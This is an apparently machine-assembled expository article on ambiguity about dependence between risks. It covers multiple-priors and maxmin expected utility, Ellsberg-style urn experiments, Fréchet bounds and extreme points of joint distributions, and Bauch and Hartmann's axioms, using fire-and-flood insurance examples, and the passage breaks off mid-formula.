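# Ambiguity about how risks are related: multiple-priors models and the separation of dependence from marginals

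## Joint distributions, ambiguity and sets of priors

Ambiguity about dependence is uncertainty about how several risks are related, not about how likely each one is. Standard decision theory describes a person's beliefs with a single probability distribution. Multiple-priors models, which economists have developed since the 1980s, use a set of distributions instead. The distributions in a set can assign the same probabilities to each risk taken alone and differ only in how the risks are related.

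This kind of ambiguity can arise whenever a payoff depends on more than one uncertain thing. An investor may know a lot about each of two shares but very little about whether they fall together. Bauch and Hartmann (2025), in *Dependence uncertainty*, give the example of a worker who owns shares in their employer and could lose their job and savings at the same time. The link between two risks can also be harder to learn than the risks themselves. In finance, this can happen because different assets trade at different times, so matching up their returns means discarding some of the data (Epstein and Halevy, 2017, *Ambiguous Correlation*).

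### Fire and flood

One example of Bauch and Hartmann's concerns a house near the sea. A fire may burn it down and a storm tide may flood it, and the owner and the insurer agree that each has probability 0.1. Each risk has two outcomes, so there are four states of the world, a *state* being one outcome for every risk. A *joint distribution* gives each state a probability:

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
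|---|---|---|---|
| **Fire** | 0.01 + a | 0.09 − a | 0.10 |
| **No fire** | 0.09 − a | 0.81 + a | 0.90 |
| **Total** | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |

The row and column totals are the *marginals*, the distributions of fire alone and of flood alone. Each marginal probability of one risk is the sum of the joint probabilities over all outcomes of the other. The marginals do not determine the joint distribution, because they are the same for every possible value of a. When a = 0, every cell is the product of its row total and its column total (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for fire and flood together), and this joint distribution is the *independent product*. No probability can be negative, so a lies between −0.01 and 0.09. Fire and flood never happen together when a = −0.01, and neither happens without the other when a = 0.09. The correlation coefficient is a/0.09, so it ranges from −1/9 to 1.

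Now take an *act*, which is an option described by what it yields in each state. The insurer offers a single contract that replaces the house if either disaster strikes. It pays in three of the four states, with probability

(0.01 + a) + (0.09 − a) + (0.09 − a) = 0.19 − a,

which can be anything from 0.10 to 0.20. If the house costs $500,000 to replace, the expected payout is somewhere between $50,000 and $100,000, and no amount of further study of fires alone or of floods alone will narrow that range. A contract covering only fire has no such problem, since it pays with probability 0.1 for every value of a.

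The combined contract is worth less the more often fire and flood occur together, because the owner can lose the house only once. Bauch and Hartmann imagine an insurer who knows that a is positive and an owner who believes the two risks are independent. The owner then overestimates the chance of needing the contract, so the insurer can overcharge even though they agree on both marginals.

### Expected utility and Ellsberg's urns

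In the standard theory a person attaches a utility u to every consequence and a probability p to every state, and values an act f by its expected utility,

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all states s. Nobody has to hand the person the probabilities. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Leonard Savage in the 1950s proposed to infer them from choices: someone who would rather stake a prize on fire than on flood counts fire as the likelier. Savage listed conditions on choices under which the inference works. One of them, the sure-thing principle, comes back below. If two acts yield the same thing in some of the states, then what they yield there should not affect the choice between them.

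Whether people should have a single p for everything is a separate question. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) describe a couple, John and Lisa, both 70 and both smokers, who look up their ten-year risk of heart disease on five medical websites. The estimates range from 25% to 53% for John and from 11% to 27% for Lisa. Gilboa and Marinacci remark that Savage's axioms may convince the couple that they ought to have a probability, but the axioms do not determine which one. Each website also gives only one person's risk at a time, so even if all five had agreed, John and Lisa would not know how likely it is that both of them develop heart disease.

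The classic evidence that people do not always behave as if they had a single p comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), which describes two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds red and black balls in a ratio unknown to the player. Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred to bet on the known urn, whether the colour was red or black.

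No probability fits these answers. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) explain in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* that the preference over red implies that red from the unknown urn has a probability below one half, and the preference over black implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to one. Ellsberg had only asked people informally what they would do, but Machina and Siniscalchi report that later experimenters confirmed the pattern. Two of Ellsberg's observations suggest that it is not just a mistake. People hardly changed their choices after seeing a small sample from the unknown urn, such as one red ball and one black. A number of people, including Savage, also kept to their choices after Ellsberg pointed out the conflict with the axioms.

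Ellsberg used the word *ambiguity* for a quality of a person's information about likelihoods, present for the unknown urn but not the known one. It depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information and on whether the sources agree, and it determines how confident the person is in any estimate. *Ambiguity aversion* is the preference for bets whose probabilities are known. The unknown urn's ambiguity concerns a single draw, so it is *marginal ambiguity*. The owner of the house by the sea, who knows both marginals but not a, faces only *dependence ambiguity*.

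### The maxmin rule

Ellsberg also proposed a rule for such choices. The person has a best estimate of the probabilities and a set of distributions that still seem reasonable. The rule scores each act by a weighted average of its expected utility under the best estimate and its lowest expected utility over the reasonable set. The weight on the best estimate reflects the person's confidence in it.

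The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, kept only the minimum. Under their *maxmin rule* a person has a set C of probability distributions, the *prior set*, and values an act by

V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(f(s)).

Suppose the set for Ellsberg's unknown urn contains every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7, and winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. A bet on red is then worth 0.3, and so is a bet on black. The same bets on the known urn are each worth 0.5, which gives Ellsberg's pattern.

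In the fire-and-flood example, let the prior set contain every a from −0.01 to 0.09. An owner without insurance, who cares only about whether the house survives, keeps it with probability 0.81 + a. The worst case is a = −0.01, which gives a value of 0.80. Someone who bets that the house will not survive wins with probability 0.19 − a. The worst case is then a = 0.09, which gives a value of 0.10. A person with this prior set thus evaluates the first act as if the disasters never coincided and the second as if they always did. No single value of a produces both evaluations, so they do not express a pessimistic belief about a. The two values add up to 0.90, which falls short of 1 by 0.10, the width of the range of a.

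Ellsberg had considered using only the minimum over the reasonable distributions, but thought this too crude because it ignores the judgments for which a person does have evidence. This objection is weaker than it seems, because his own rule is a maxmin rule with a smaller set. If the best estimate is independence, with weight 1/4, and the reasonable set is the whole range of a, the value under his rule of the bet that pays if the house does not survive is 1/4 × 0.19 + 3/4 × 0.10 = 0.1225. The maxmin rule gives the same number if the prior set contains only the values of a from −0.0075 to 0.0675, which is the original range shrunk by a quarter towards zero. The two rules agree for every act, because averaging with a fixed estimate is the same as moving each distribution in the set part of the way towards that estimate.

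A set of priors can reflect a person's caution as well as their evidence, so it need not be the set of distributions that the evidence leaves open. Two people with identical information can have different sets because one is more cautious, and an observer who sees only their choices cannot tell how much of the difference comes from information and how much from temperament.

### Acts as lotteries, and the axioms

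Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on choices, as Savage had done for expected utility. Their conditions concern a kind of act that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. An ordinary money act yields an amount in each state, such as $100 if there is a fire and nothing otherwise. An *Anscombe–Aumann act* instead yields a *lottery* in each state, such as a 30% chance of $100 if there is a fire and a 60% chance if there is none. The lecture notes *Anscombe & Aumann Subjective Expected Utility* (2025), from the University of Pittsburgh, use the usual example of a horse race followed by a spin of a roulette wheel. The odds are known for the wheel but not for the race, and the winning horse determines which wheel the player spins.

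This device gives a clear meaning to mixing two acts, because one can mix their lotteries state by state. An equal mixture of "$100 if fire" and "$100 if no fire" gives a 50% chance of $100 in every state. Averaging the money instead would give $50 for certain in every state, which is equivalent only for a person whose utility is proportional to money. An act that yields the same lottery in every state is a *constant act*, and it involves no ambiguity.

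In the version published in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler state six axioms. Four are standard:

- *Weak order*: the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- *Continuity*: if f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse.
- *Monotonicity*: if f yields a lottery at least as good as g does in every state, f is at least as good as g.
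- *Non-degeneracy*: the person is not indifferent between all acts.

The remaining two axioms replace the classical independence axiom, under which a preference for f over g survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third act h. One of them, *certainty-independence*, is a weaker form of that axiom. Ellsberg's unknown urn shows why a weaker form is needed. Suppose a person is indifferent between a bet on red and a bet on black, and each bet is mixed half and half with the bet on red. The first mixture is just the bet on red again, and the second pays with a 50% chance whichever colour is drawn. Classical independence makes the person indifferent between the two mixtures, so a bet on the unknown urn must be exactly as good as a known 50% chance, which rules out Ellsberg's pattern.

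If one sympathises with Ellsberg's subjects, the classical independence condition fails because bets on red and black hedge each other. Certainty-independence therefore keeps the condition only when h is a constant act, which cannot hedge anything and dilutes f and g equally. Gilboa and Schmeidler also argue that people find mixtures with a constant act easier to picture than mixtures with an arbitrary act, and so are less likely to reverse their preference.

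Under *uncertainty aversion*, a person who is indifferent between f and g finds any mixture of the two at least as good as either. If the probability of red ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 across the set of priors, bets on red and black are worth 0.3 each, while an even mixture, which hedges between them, is worth 0.5.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all the axioms except non-degeneracy if and only if they follow the maxmin rule for some utility function and some non-empty, closed and convex set of priors. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members.) If non-degeneracy also holds, the set is unique, provided one can observe choices among all Anscombe–Aumann acts.

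The proof represents each act as a list of utilities, one per state. Every act is exactly as good as some constant act, whose utility is taken as the act's value. By certainty-independence, adding the same amount to every entry in the list adds that amount to the value, and multiplying every entry by a positive factor multiplies the value by that factor. By uncertainty aversion, the value of an average of two lists is at least the average of their values. A function with these properties is the minimum of a family of linear functions, just as the height of a dome at each point is the minimum height of the planes that touch it from above. Monotonicity then makes each linear function an expectation under some probability distribution, and those distributions make up the prior set.

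The axioms apply to a list of states and make no reference to separate risks, so they apply in the same way whether the four states in the table above are pairs of outcomes or four unrelated things. A prior set over fire and flood may therefore contain doubt about the marginals, doubt about a, or both, and the general theorem gives no way to distinguish them.

### Two urns of unknown composition

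Ellsberg's comparison cannot do the sorting either. One of his urns has a known composition, which leaves no room for doubt about how the two compositions are related. Epstein and Halevy changed the set-up so that there is. Each of two urns contains two balls, and each ball is either red or black. The player learns nothing else, neither about the urns singly nor about any connection between them. Someone then draws one ball from each urn. There are four states and four bets, all with the same prize:

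| Bet | Red, red | Red, black | Black, red | Black, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** (red from urn 1) | wins | wins | loses | loses |
| **B1** (black from urn 1) | loses | loses | wins | wins |
| **Same** colour | wins | loses | loses | wins |
| **Different** colours | loses | wins | wins | loses |

A person who strictly prefers R1 to Same and B1 to Different shows the pattern called *One over Two*, because they would rather bet on one urn than on two. The reverse pattern, strictly preferring Same to R1 and Different to B1, is *Two over One*. Epstein and Halevy found both patterns among their laboratory subjects.

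No single probability distribution P is compatible with One over Two. Such a distribution would have to satisfy P(R1) > P(Same) and P(B1) > P(Different). R1 and B1 together cover every state exactly once, and so do Same and Different, so adding the two inequalities gives 1 > 1. Reversing the inequalities rules out Two over One in the same way.

A second proof from the table locates the inconsistency more precisely. R1 and Same both win on red-red, so the choice between them should depend on whether red-black is likelier than black-black. B1 and Different both win on black-red, so that choice should depend on the same comparison. A person who shows One over Two treats red-black as likelier in the first choice and black-black as likelier in the second. This violates the sure-thing principle, as do the choices Ellsberg found.

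Both proofs assume only *probabilistic sophistication*, not expected utility. For bets like these, probabilistic sophistication means that there is some probability distribution under which the person always prefers to bet on the likelier event. Both preferences are necessary for the conclusion, because someone who prefers R1 to Same may simply think that urn 1 is mostly red, or that the experimenter filled the urns with opposite colours. The second comparison rules out such explanations, just as Ellsberg needed bets on black as well as red.

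A cautious person might choose this way because both Same and Different depend on how the two urns' compositions are related, which is unknown. Same is a good bet if the compositions are similar and a bad one if one urn leans red and the other black, while the reverse is true of Different. But the composition of urn 1 is also unknown, so R1 and B1 are not safe either, and the choice depends on which uncertainty worries the person more. The maxmin rule accommodates both patterns, as two extreme sets of priors show.

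Suppose first that the person is sure that each urn yields red with probability one half but has no idea how the draws are related. The prior set then contains every joint distribution with those marginals. R1 and B1 are worth 0.5. Same is worth 0 because the set includes a distribution under which the colours always differ, and Different is worth 0 because it includes one under which they always match. The person therefore shows One over Two. So would a person who allowed for slight dependence in either direction, because the worst-case probabilities of Same and Different would both still be below one half.

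Suppose instead that the person is sure the draws are independent and thinks the probability of red in each urn could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, whatever it is in the other urn. R1 and B1 now fall to 0.3. The worst case for Same is one urn at 0.3 and the other at 0.7, where the colours match with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Different has the same minimum, reached when both urns are at 0.3 or both at 0.7. Each two-urn bet therefore beats each one-urn bet, which is the pattern Two over One.

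Real players of Epstein and Halevy's game have reason to doubt both the odds in each urn and how the urns are related, so Epstein and Halevy call their measure a relative one. Preferring One to Two reveals more aversion to dependence ambiguity than to marginal ambiguity, and the reverse preference reveals the opposite, but neither shows how strong either aversion is. Indifference among all four bets is even harder to interpret. A person who regards the draws as independent, with even odds in each urn, would be indifferent, but so would a person who dislikes both kinds of ambiguity and whose two aversions happen to balance.

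## All the joint distributions that fit given marginals

Someone who knows how likely each risk is can narrow the possible joint distributions to those with the known marginals. The set of all such distributions is the *full marginal class*, which probability theorists call the Fréchet class, after Maurice Fréchet. It is never empty, because it always contains the independent product. For fire and flood, it consists of the tables with a between −0.01 and 0.09.

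The full marginal class is the largest prior set consistent with the known marginals. Conditions on choices can ensure that a person's prior set lies within this class without ensuring that it includes the whole class. Someone who knows a little about the dependence might use a much smaller set.

### How often two events can coincide

Let A and B be events with probabilities α and β. They cannot happen together more often than the rarer of them happens at all. The probability that at least one happens is α + β − P(A and B), and this cannot exceed 1. Together these two facts give the *Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds*:

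max(α + β − 1, 0) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(α, β).

Every value of P(A and B) in this range is possible. Given P(A and B), the marginals determine the other three cells of the two-by-two table, and no cell is negative exactly when P(A and B) is within the bounds. *A subcopula characterization of dependence for the Multivariate Bernoulli Distribution* (2024) describes every such table with three numbers: the two marginal probabilities and a dependence parameter that must stay within the bounds.

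For fire and flood, the bounds are 0 and 0.1. The lower bound is above zero only when the two probabilities add up to more than 1. For example, events with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 must occur together with probability at least 0.7. The distance between the bounds equals the smallest of α, β, 1 − α and 1 − β. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both events have probability 0.5, and it shrinks to zero as either probability approaches 0 or 1.

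Bauch and Hartmann apply the same reasoning to climate policy. A government can cut emissions, or it can spray aerosols into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. In their stylised example, spraying has devastating ecological consequences only if the climate is highly sensitive to greenhouse gases and the atmosphere also reacts to the aerosols in a particular way. Suppose these two conditions have probabilities 0.3 and 0.4. The probability of disaster is 0.12 if they are independent, but a cautious government that knows only the marginals has to allow for a probability as high as 0.3. The value of cutting emissions depends only on climate sensitivity, so doubt about the dependence does not affect it. A government that becomes less sure of the dependence will therefore find spraying less attractive, even if spraying previously looked safer.

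### Dependence as a movement of probability

Bauch and Hartmann show that one can write any joint distribution p in exactly one way as

p = p₁ ⊗ … ⊗ pₙ + q,

where p₁ ⊗ … ⊗ pₙ is the independent product of its marginals and q is a *dependence structure*. A dependence structure gives each state a positive or negative number, and for every outcome of every risk, the numbers in the states with that outcome add up to zero. The proof is short. The distribution p and the independent product have the same marginals, so their difference has marginals of zero. Conversely, adding any such q to the independent product leaves the marginals as they were, and the result is a probability distribution as long as no state falls below zero.

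For fire and flood, q is the part of the table that contains a:

| | Flood | No flood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fire** | +a | −a | 0 |
| **No fire** | −a | +a | 0 |
| **Total** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a is positive, it moves probability from two opposite corners of a rectangle to the other two. Each row and column gains as much as it loses.

The same move works in larger tables. Suppose the flood can be absent, minor or major. One can add 0.01 to "fire, major flood" and to "no fire, no flood", and subtract 0.01 from "fire, no flood" and from "no fire, major flood". The minor-flood column does not change. With a third risk, such as an earthquake, one side of the rectangle stands for the earthquake and the other for fire and flood combined. Probability can move from "all three disasters" and "no disaster" to "fire and flood only" and "earthquake only" without changing how likely each disaster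 is. Combinations of such moves generate every dependence structure.

The rectangle also shows how much an act depends on the link between the risks. If a move adds ε to the top-left and bottom-right corners and subtracts it from the other two, expected utility changes by

ε × (u(top left) + u(bottom right) − u(top right) − u(bottom left)).

For a contract that pays 1 after a fire, the term in brackets is 1 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 0, so the contract's value never changes. For the contract that pays 1 after either disaster, the term is 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1. If that contract pays $500,000 for the house, every 0.01 of probability moved this way lowers the insurer's expected payout by $5,000.

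### How many numbers the marginals leave open

The dimension of the class is the number of independent directions in which q can move. If risk i has mᵢ outcomes, Bauch and Hartmann's formula is

dimension = (m₁ × … × mₙ) − Σ(mᵢ − 1) − 1.

Each state's probability is an unknown. Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 removes one degree of freedom, and each marginal removes another mᵢ − 1, because its last entry follows from the rest.

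Two binary risks leave 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 free number, a. Three leave 8 − 3 − 1 = 4, which can be taken as the probabilities of the three pairs of disasters and of all three together. Ten binary risks have ten marginal probabilities but leave 1,013 numbers free. The dimension of the class does not depend on the marginals, provided every outcome has some chance of happening, but its extent does. If fire had probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, a would still be the one free number, but its range would be a hundredth as wide.

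### Extreme points and worst cases

The full marginal class is defined by linear equations and the condition that no probability is negative, so with finitely many states it is a convex polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. Its corners, or *extreme points*, are the members that are not weighted averages of two other members. Every member is a weighted average of extreme points.

Bauch and Hartmann prove that the extreme points are the distributions with *minimal support*, meaning that no other member of the class gives probability zero to all the same states. To see why, suppose that p is not an extreme point. Then p can move slightly in some direction and in the opposite direction without leaving the class. Neither move can change the probability of a state that has probability zero under p, since one of the two would make it negative. Continuing in one of the directions eventually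 reduces another state's probability to zero, so p does not have minimal support. Conversely, if some other member p′ is zero wherever p is, then p can move slightly towards p′ or directly away from it without leaving the class, so p is not an extreme point.

The extreme points are all minimal, but they can differ in how many states are possible. There are three when a = −0.01, because fire and flood never coincide, and only two when a = 0.09. Bauch and Hartmann also show that the extreme points are the local maxima of *mutual information*, which measures how much the outcome of one risk reveals about the others. Mutual information is about 0.47 bits when a = 0.09 but only 0.016 bits when a = −0.01, because learning that a rare disaster has not happened reveals very little about another rare disaster.

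With three risks the extreme points are less obvious. Fontana and Semeraro (2025), in *Geometrical representation and dependence structure of three-dimensional Bernoulli distributions*, found all of them for three binary risks with the same probability p. There are six if p is at most 1/3, nine if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and six again at exactly 1/2. Each has at most four possible states. For fire, flood and earthquake, each with probability 0.1, the six extreme points produce the following probabilities, with the independent product added for comparison:

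| Joint distribution | At least one disaster | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three always strike together | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| They strike only in pairs, each pair equally often | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Two always strike together, the third alone (three versions) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| They strike only one at a time | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent product | 0.271 | 0.028 | 0.001 |

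An insurer that pays out when at least two of three disasters strike in the same year, each with a probability of 0.10, faces a worst-case payout probability of 0.15. This occurs when the disasters strike only in pairs, since a third disaster in the same year would cost the insurer nothing extra. Under the strongest positive dependence, where all three disasters coincide, the probability is only 0.10. A stress test that assumed perfect dependence would therefore understate the worst case.

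The last of the six extreme points also has no counterpart when the risks are more likely. Two risks can be mutually exclusive if neither has a probability above one half, but three risks with probability 0.4 each cannot all be mutually exclusive, because their probabilities add up to 1.2. The lower Fréchet–Hoeffding bound, which describes the most negative dependence between two risks, therefore need not correspond to any joint distribution when there are three.

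To find the worst case of any act f, one solves a *linear programme*: choose the probabilities p(s) to minimise Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), subject to the marginal totals and to p(s) ≥ 0. The objective is linear, so some extreme point attains the minimum. The number of extreme points soon grows too large to list them all, but the standard simplex method does not need a list. It moves from one extreme point to a better neighbouring one until no neighbour is better. The number of states is a harder limit, since thirty binary risks have more than a billion joint states.

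Every linear programme also has a dual. Here the dual is to find, among the combinations of single-risk acts that never yield more than f, the one with the highest expected value. For example, the uninsured owner's act yields 1 if the house survives and has a maxmin value of 0.80. A combination that yields 1, less 1 if there is a fire and less 1 if there is a flood, never yields more than the owner's act. Its expected value is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.80 under every joint distribution with these marginals, so the expected value of the owner's act cannot fall below 0.80. The maxmin value of an act over the full marginal class is thus the highest expected value that knowledge of the separate risks can guarantee.

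Finding extreme values over such a class is called the *Fréchet problem*. According to *Distributionally robust goal-reaching optimization in the presence of background risk* (2021), Makarov in 1981 and Rüschendorf in 1982 independently solved it for the probability that the sum of two risks reaches a given threshold. A firm can be more likely to fail when its losses do not rise together. Suppose each of two losses is 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability, and the firm fails if they total 6 or more. If the losses are always equal, it fails with probability 1/2. If instead a 2 on either always comes with a 4 on the other, and a 3 with a 3, it fails with probability 3/4. This is the highest possible probability, because the firm never fails when the first loss is 1.

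### Which events have a known probability

The four fire-and-flood states give sixteen possible events, and only six of these have the same probability for every a: fire, no fire, flood, no flood, the certain event and the impossible event. "Fire and flood" is not one of the six, although it is the intersection of two of them.

If the probability of an event is known, so is the probability of its complement, and if two events cannot both happen, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities. A collection of events that includes the certain event and is closed under complements and unions of disjoint events is a *λ-system*, also called a Dynkin system. (With infinitely many states, the definition also covers countable unions.) Ordinary probability theory works with an *algebra* of events, which is also closed under intersections. According to Derr and Williamson (2023),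 in *Systems of Precision*, the smallest λ-system that is not an algebra has six events on four states. The fire-and-flood events have exactly this structure. They note that this situation also arises with data, for instance when privacy rules let an analyst query each attribute of a data set but not several at once.

Two priors are enough to make the dependence between two events ambiguous. In an example from *Ambiguity, Measurability and Multiple Priors* (Amarante, 2003), both priors give events A and B probability 1/2 each, but the probability that both events happen is 1/8 under one and 3/8 under the other.

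Jiankang Zhang proposed a definition meant to identify events of known probability from choices alone, and Larry Epstein and Zhang proposed another. *Ambiguous Events and Maxmin Expected Utility* (Amarante and Filiz, 2004) sets out both. Zhang calls an event T unambiguous if, whenever two acts yield the same prize outside T, changing that prize does not change how the acts are ranked, and if the complement of T passes the same test. Epstein and Zhang apply the test only to pairs in which one act is the other with two prizes swapped between two parts of T.

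The event "fire and flood" fails Zhang's test under the maxmin rule with the full marginal class. Let f yield utility 1 if there is a fire without a flood, and let g yield 0.05 if there is no disaster. If both acts yield 0 when fire and flood coincide, f is worth 0, because the disasters might always coincide, and g is worth 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. If both acts instead yield 1 when fire and flood coincide, f becomes a bet on fire, worth 0.10, while g is still worth 0.04, because in its worst case the disasters never coincide. The same change to both acts has reversed their ranking. Fire itself passes the test, because a prize paid whenever there is no fire adds the same amount to both acts under every prior.

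If the unambiguous events formed an algebra, then whenever fire and flood were each unambiguous, the joint event "fire and flood" would have to be unambiguous too. Zhang and Epstein therefore used λ-systems, which don't require this. Their original claim was slightly too strong, since Igor Kopylov later showed, as Amarante and Filiz report, that events satisfying either definition need not form a λ-system. Amarante and Filiz prove that they do under the maxmin rule, given some technical conditions on the priors.

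### Why the Choquet and maxmin values differ

Let v(E) be the lowest probability of an event E over the full marginal class. This *lower probability* is *convex* if, for all events E and F,

v(E or F) + v(E and F) ≥ v(E) + v(F).

Fire and flood violate the condition. Each has a lower probability of 0.1, so the right side is 0.2. The lower probability of at least one disaster is 0.1 and that of both is 0, so the left side is 0.1. Under any single distribution the two sides are equal. The left side is smaller here because its two minima occur at opposite ends of the range of a. The probability of at least one disaster is lowest at a = 0.09, and the probability of both is lowest at a = −0.01.

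David Schmeidler published a rival to the maxmin rule, *Choquet expected utility*, in 1989. It needs only v, not the set of priors. It divides an act into layers of utility and multiplies each layer by the lower probability of reaching it. If v is convex, the result equals the maxmin value.

Suppose an owner has two separate policies, one paying 1 after a fire and the other 1 after a flood. The expected total is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 under every joint distribution, so the maxmin value is 0.2. The Choquet rule values a first unit, paid if at least one disaster strikes, at 0.10, which is its probability if the disasters always coincide. It values a second unit, paid if both strike, at 0, which is its probability if they never coincide. The total is 0.10, half of what the policies are worth under any distribution in the class.

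Bauch and Hartmann give a similar example with two acts whose expected utility is 2.5 whatever the dependence. The maxmin rule ranks them equally, while the Choquet rule assigns 2 to one and 1.5 to the other. They conclude that doubt about dependence allows more varied attitudes than it would if v were convex. But the Choquet rule with this v is hard to defend as a rule for someone who is sure of the marginals, because it penalises acts whose expected utility that person knows exactly.

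### When the pairs are known too

Suppose the insurer has also studied fire, flood and earthquake in pairs, and found that both disasters in each pair strike in the same year with probability 0.01, as they would under independence. Three of the four free numbers are now known, leaving only t, the probability that all three strike in the same year. Each pair strikes without the third disaster with probability 0.01 − t, so t can be anything from 0 to 0.01. Under full independence, it would be 0.001. A contract that pays $10 million after a triple disaster would then have an expected payout of $10,000, but the expected payout could be anything from $0 to $100,000 given the pairwise probabilities alone. With ten binary risks, knowing the probabilities for all 45 pairs would still leave 968 of the 1,013 free numbers unknown.

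Some joint distribution always fits a given set of marginals, but there may be none that also fits a given set of pairwise probabilities. Suppose three risks each have probability 1/2, any two both occur with probability x, and all three occur with probability t. The probability that none occurs is then 1 − 1.5 + 3x − t. This cannot be negative, so x must be at least 1/6, which means that the three correlations cannot all be below −1/3, although any one pair on its own could have a correlation as low as −1. *Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (Fontana and Semeraro, 2017) reduces the general question for binary risks to a system of linear equations. The method determines whether a given set of correlations fits the marginals and, if it does, constructs a joint distribution that has them.

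Such inconsistencies can easily arise when different pairs are estimated from different samples. No joint distribution then fits all the estimates, so the prior set is empty and the maxmin value of every act is undefined until the insurer revises at least one estimate.

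## Axioms for known marginals and unknown dependence

Bauch and Hartmann build a theory of choice on acts whose value does not depend on how the risks are related. Their axioms, as revised in May 2026, require expected-utility behaviour for these acts and very little for others. Someone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if they knew how likely each risk is, so any ambiguity that remains in their choices is only about how the risks are related.

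### The case for fixing the marginals

Epstein and Halevy's bets reveal only whether a person is more averse to marginal or to dependence ambiguity. If the marginals are known, dependence is the only possible source of ambiguity, and an observer can measure it directly. The assumption also fits many practical cases. For example, an insurer may have decades of records on fires and on floods but very few records of a house suffering both in the same year.

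In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Bauch and Hartmann took a person's marginal probabilities for each risk as given and added an axiom to keep choices consistent with them. In the revised version, they derive the marginals from the person's choices, as Savage did for probabilities in his theory.

The approach needs a list of risks at the outset, and this is its weak point. The four fire-and-flood states can also be described by whether there is a fire and whether exactly one disaster strikes. Under this description, "exactly one disaster" is a single risk with unknown probability 0.18 − 2a, while a flood becomes a fact about how the two risks combine, and its probability is known. The same person with the same prior set would then have marginal ambiguity. Choices among acts on four unlabelled states cannot determine which description is right, so the reason for preferring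 one has to come from outside the theory. For the house by the sea, there is a good reason to treat fire and flood as the two risks, since they have separate causes and separate records. Such a reason is harder to find for a share price, because an analyst can break its movements down into factors in several ways.

### Acts that dependence cannot affect

An act is *dependence-neutral* if its expected utility is the same under every joint distribution with the same marginals. Joint distributions with the same marginals differ only by a dependence structure q, so an act f is neutral exactly when Σ q(s) · u(f(s)) = 0 for every q. With fire and flood this comes down to one equation:

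u(both) + u(neither) = u(fire only) + u(flood only).

Whether an act satisfies the equation can depend on the utility function. Suppose the owner has two policies, one paying $100 after a fire and the other $100 after a flood. If utility is proportional to money, both sides equal 200 and the pair of policies is neutral. If utility is the square root of money, the left side is about 14.1 and the right side is 20. The owner would then prefer the disasters to happen separately, because a second $100 adds less utility than the first.

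Now suppose a fair coin decides which of the two policies the owner receives. The owner gets $100 for certain if both disasters strike, has a 50% chance of it if one does, and gets nothing if neither does. The equation becomes

u($100) + u($0) = 2 × (½ u($100) + ½ u($0)),

which holds for every u. The coin averages the chances of winning instead of adding the payments, and expected utility is linear in chances.

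Bauch and Hartmann prove that this example is typical: the acts that are neutral for everyone who evaluates lotteries by expected utility are exactly the mixtures of acts that each depend on one risk. Such mixtures are neutral because the marginals determine the value of each part. Conversely, for any prize z, a neutral act must be neutral under the utility function that equals 1 for z and 0 for every other prize, so the chance of winning z satisfies the equation above. That chance is therefore a base level plus an amount that depends only on fire and an amount that depends only on flood. If the base level is the chance in the state where z is least likely, none of these amounts is negative.

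The last step is to turn the amounts into lotteries. The chances of all prizes add up to 1 in every state, so the fire amounts, summed over all prizes, have the same total whether or not there is a fire. This total is the weight of the fire act in the mixture, and dividing the amounts by it gives the fire act's lotteries. The same step produces the flood act. The base levels form a constant lottery, which can be absorbed into either act.

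The restriction to expected utility over lotteries matters because a person with some other attitude to lotteries might assign any value to a 50% chance, and the coin toss would then not be neutral. Only acts that depend on a single risk are neutral for every utility function on lotteries.

### The five axioms

Let N be the set of mixtures of single-risk acts. Write f ≽ g if f is at least as good as g, and f ≻ g if f is strictly better. With shortened names, Bauch and Hartmann's axioms are:

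- *Non-trivial weak order*: this combines Gilboa and Schmeidler's weak order and non-degeneracy.
- *Neutral continuity*: if f ≻ g ≻ h, with f and h in N and g any act, there are λ and κ strictly between 0 and 1 such that λf + (1 − λ)h ≻ g ≻ κf + (1 − κ)h.
- *Unboundedness*: there are lotteries x ≻ y such that, for every λ strictly between 0 and 1, some lottery w is bad enough that y ≻ λw + (1 − λ)x, and some lottery z is good enough that λz + (1 − λ)y ≻ x.
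- *Neutral independence*: for all f, g and h in N and every λ strictly between 0 and 1, f ≽ g if and only if λf + (1 − λ)h ≽ λg + (1 − λ)h.
- *Neutral dominance*: for any act f and any g in N, if f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g, and if g(s) ≽ f(s) in every state, then g ≽ f.

Neutral independence is the central axiom. Gilboa and Schmeidler applied the classical independence condition to all acts but allowed mixing only with constant ones. Neutral independence allows mixing with any neutral act but applies only when the acts being compared are also neutral. A person therefore gains nothing by tossing a coin between equally good bets on fire and on flood. The axioms contain no counterpart to uncertainty aversion, so they also allow a person to like ambiguity about dependence.

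### From the axioms to a formula

Let P be the full marginal class. Bauch and Hartmann's Theorem 1 states that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if the person values every act by

V(f) = α(f) · min EU(f) + (1 − α(f)) · max EU(f),

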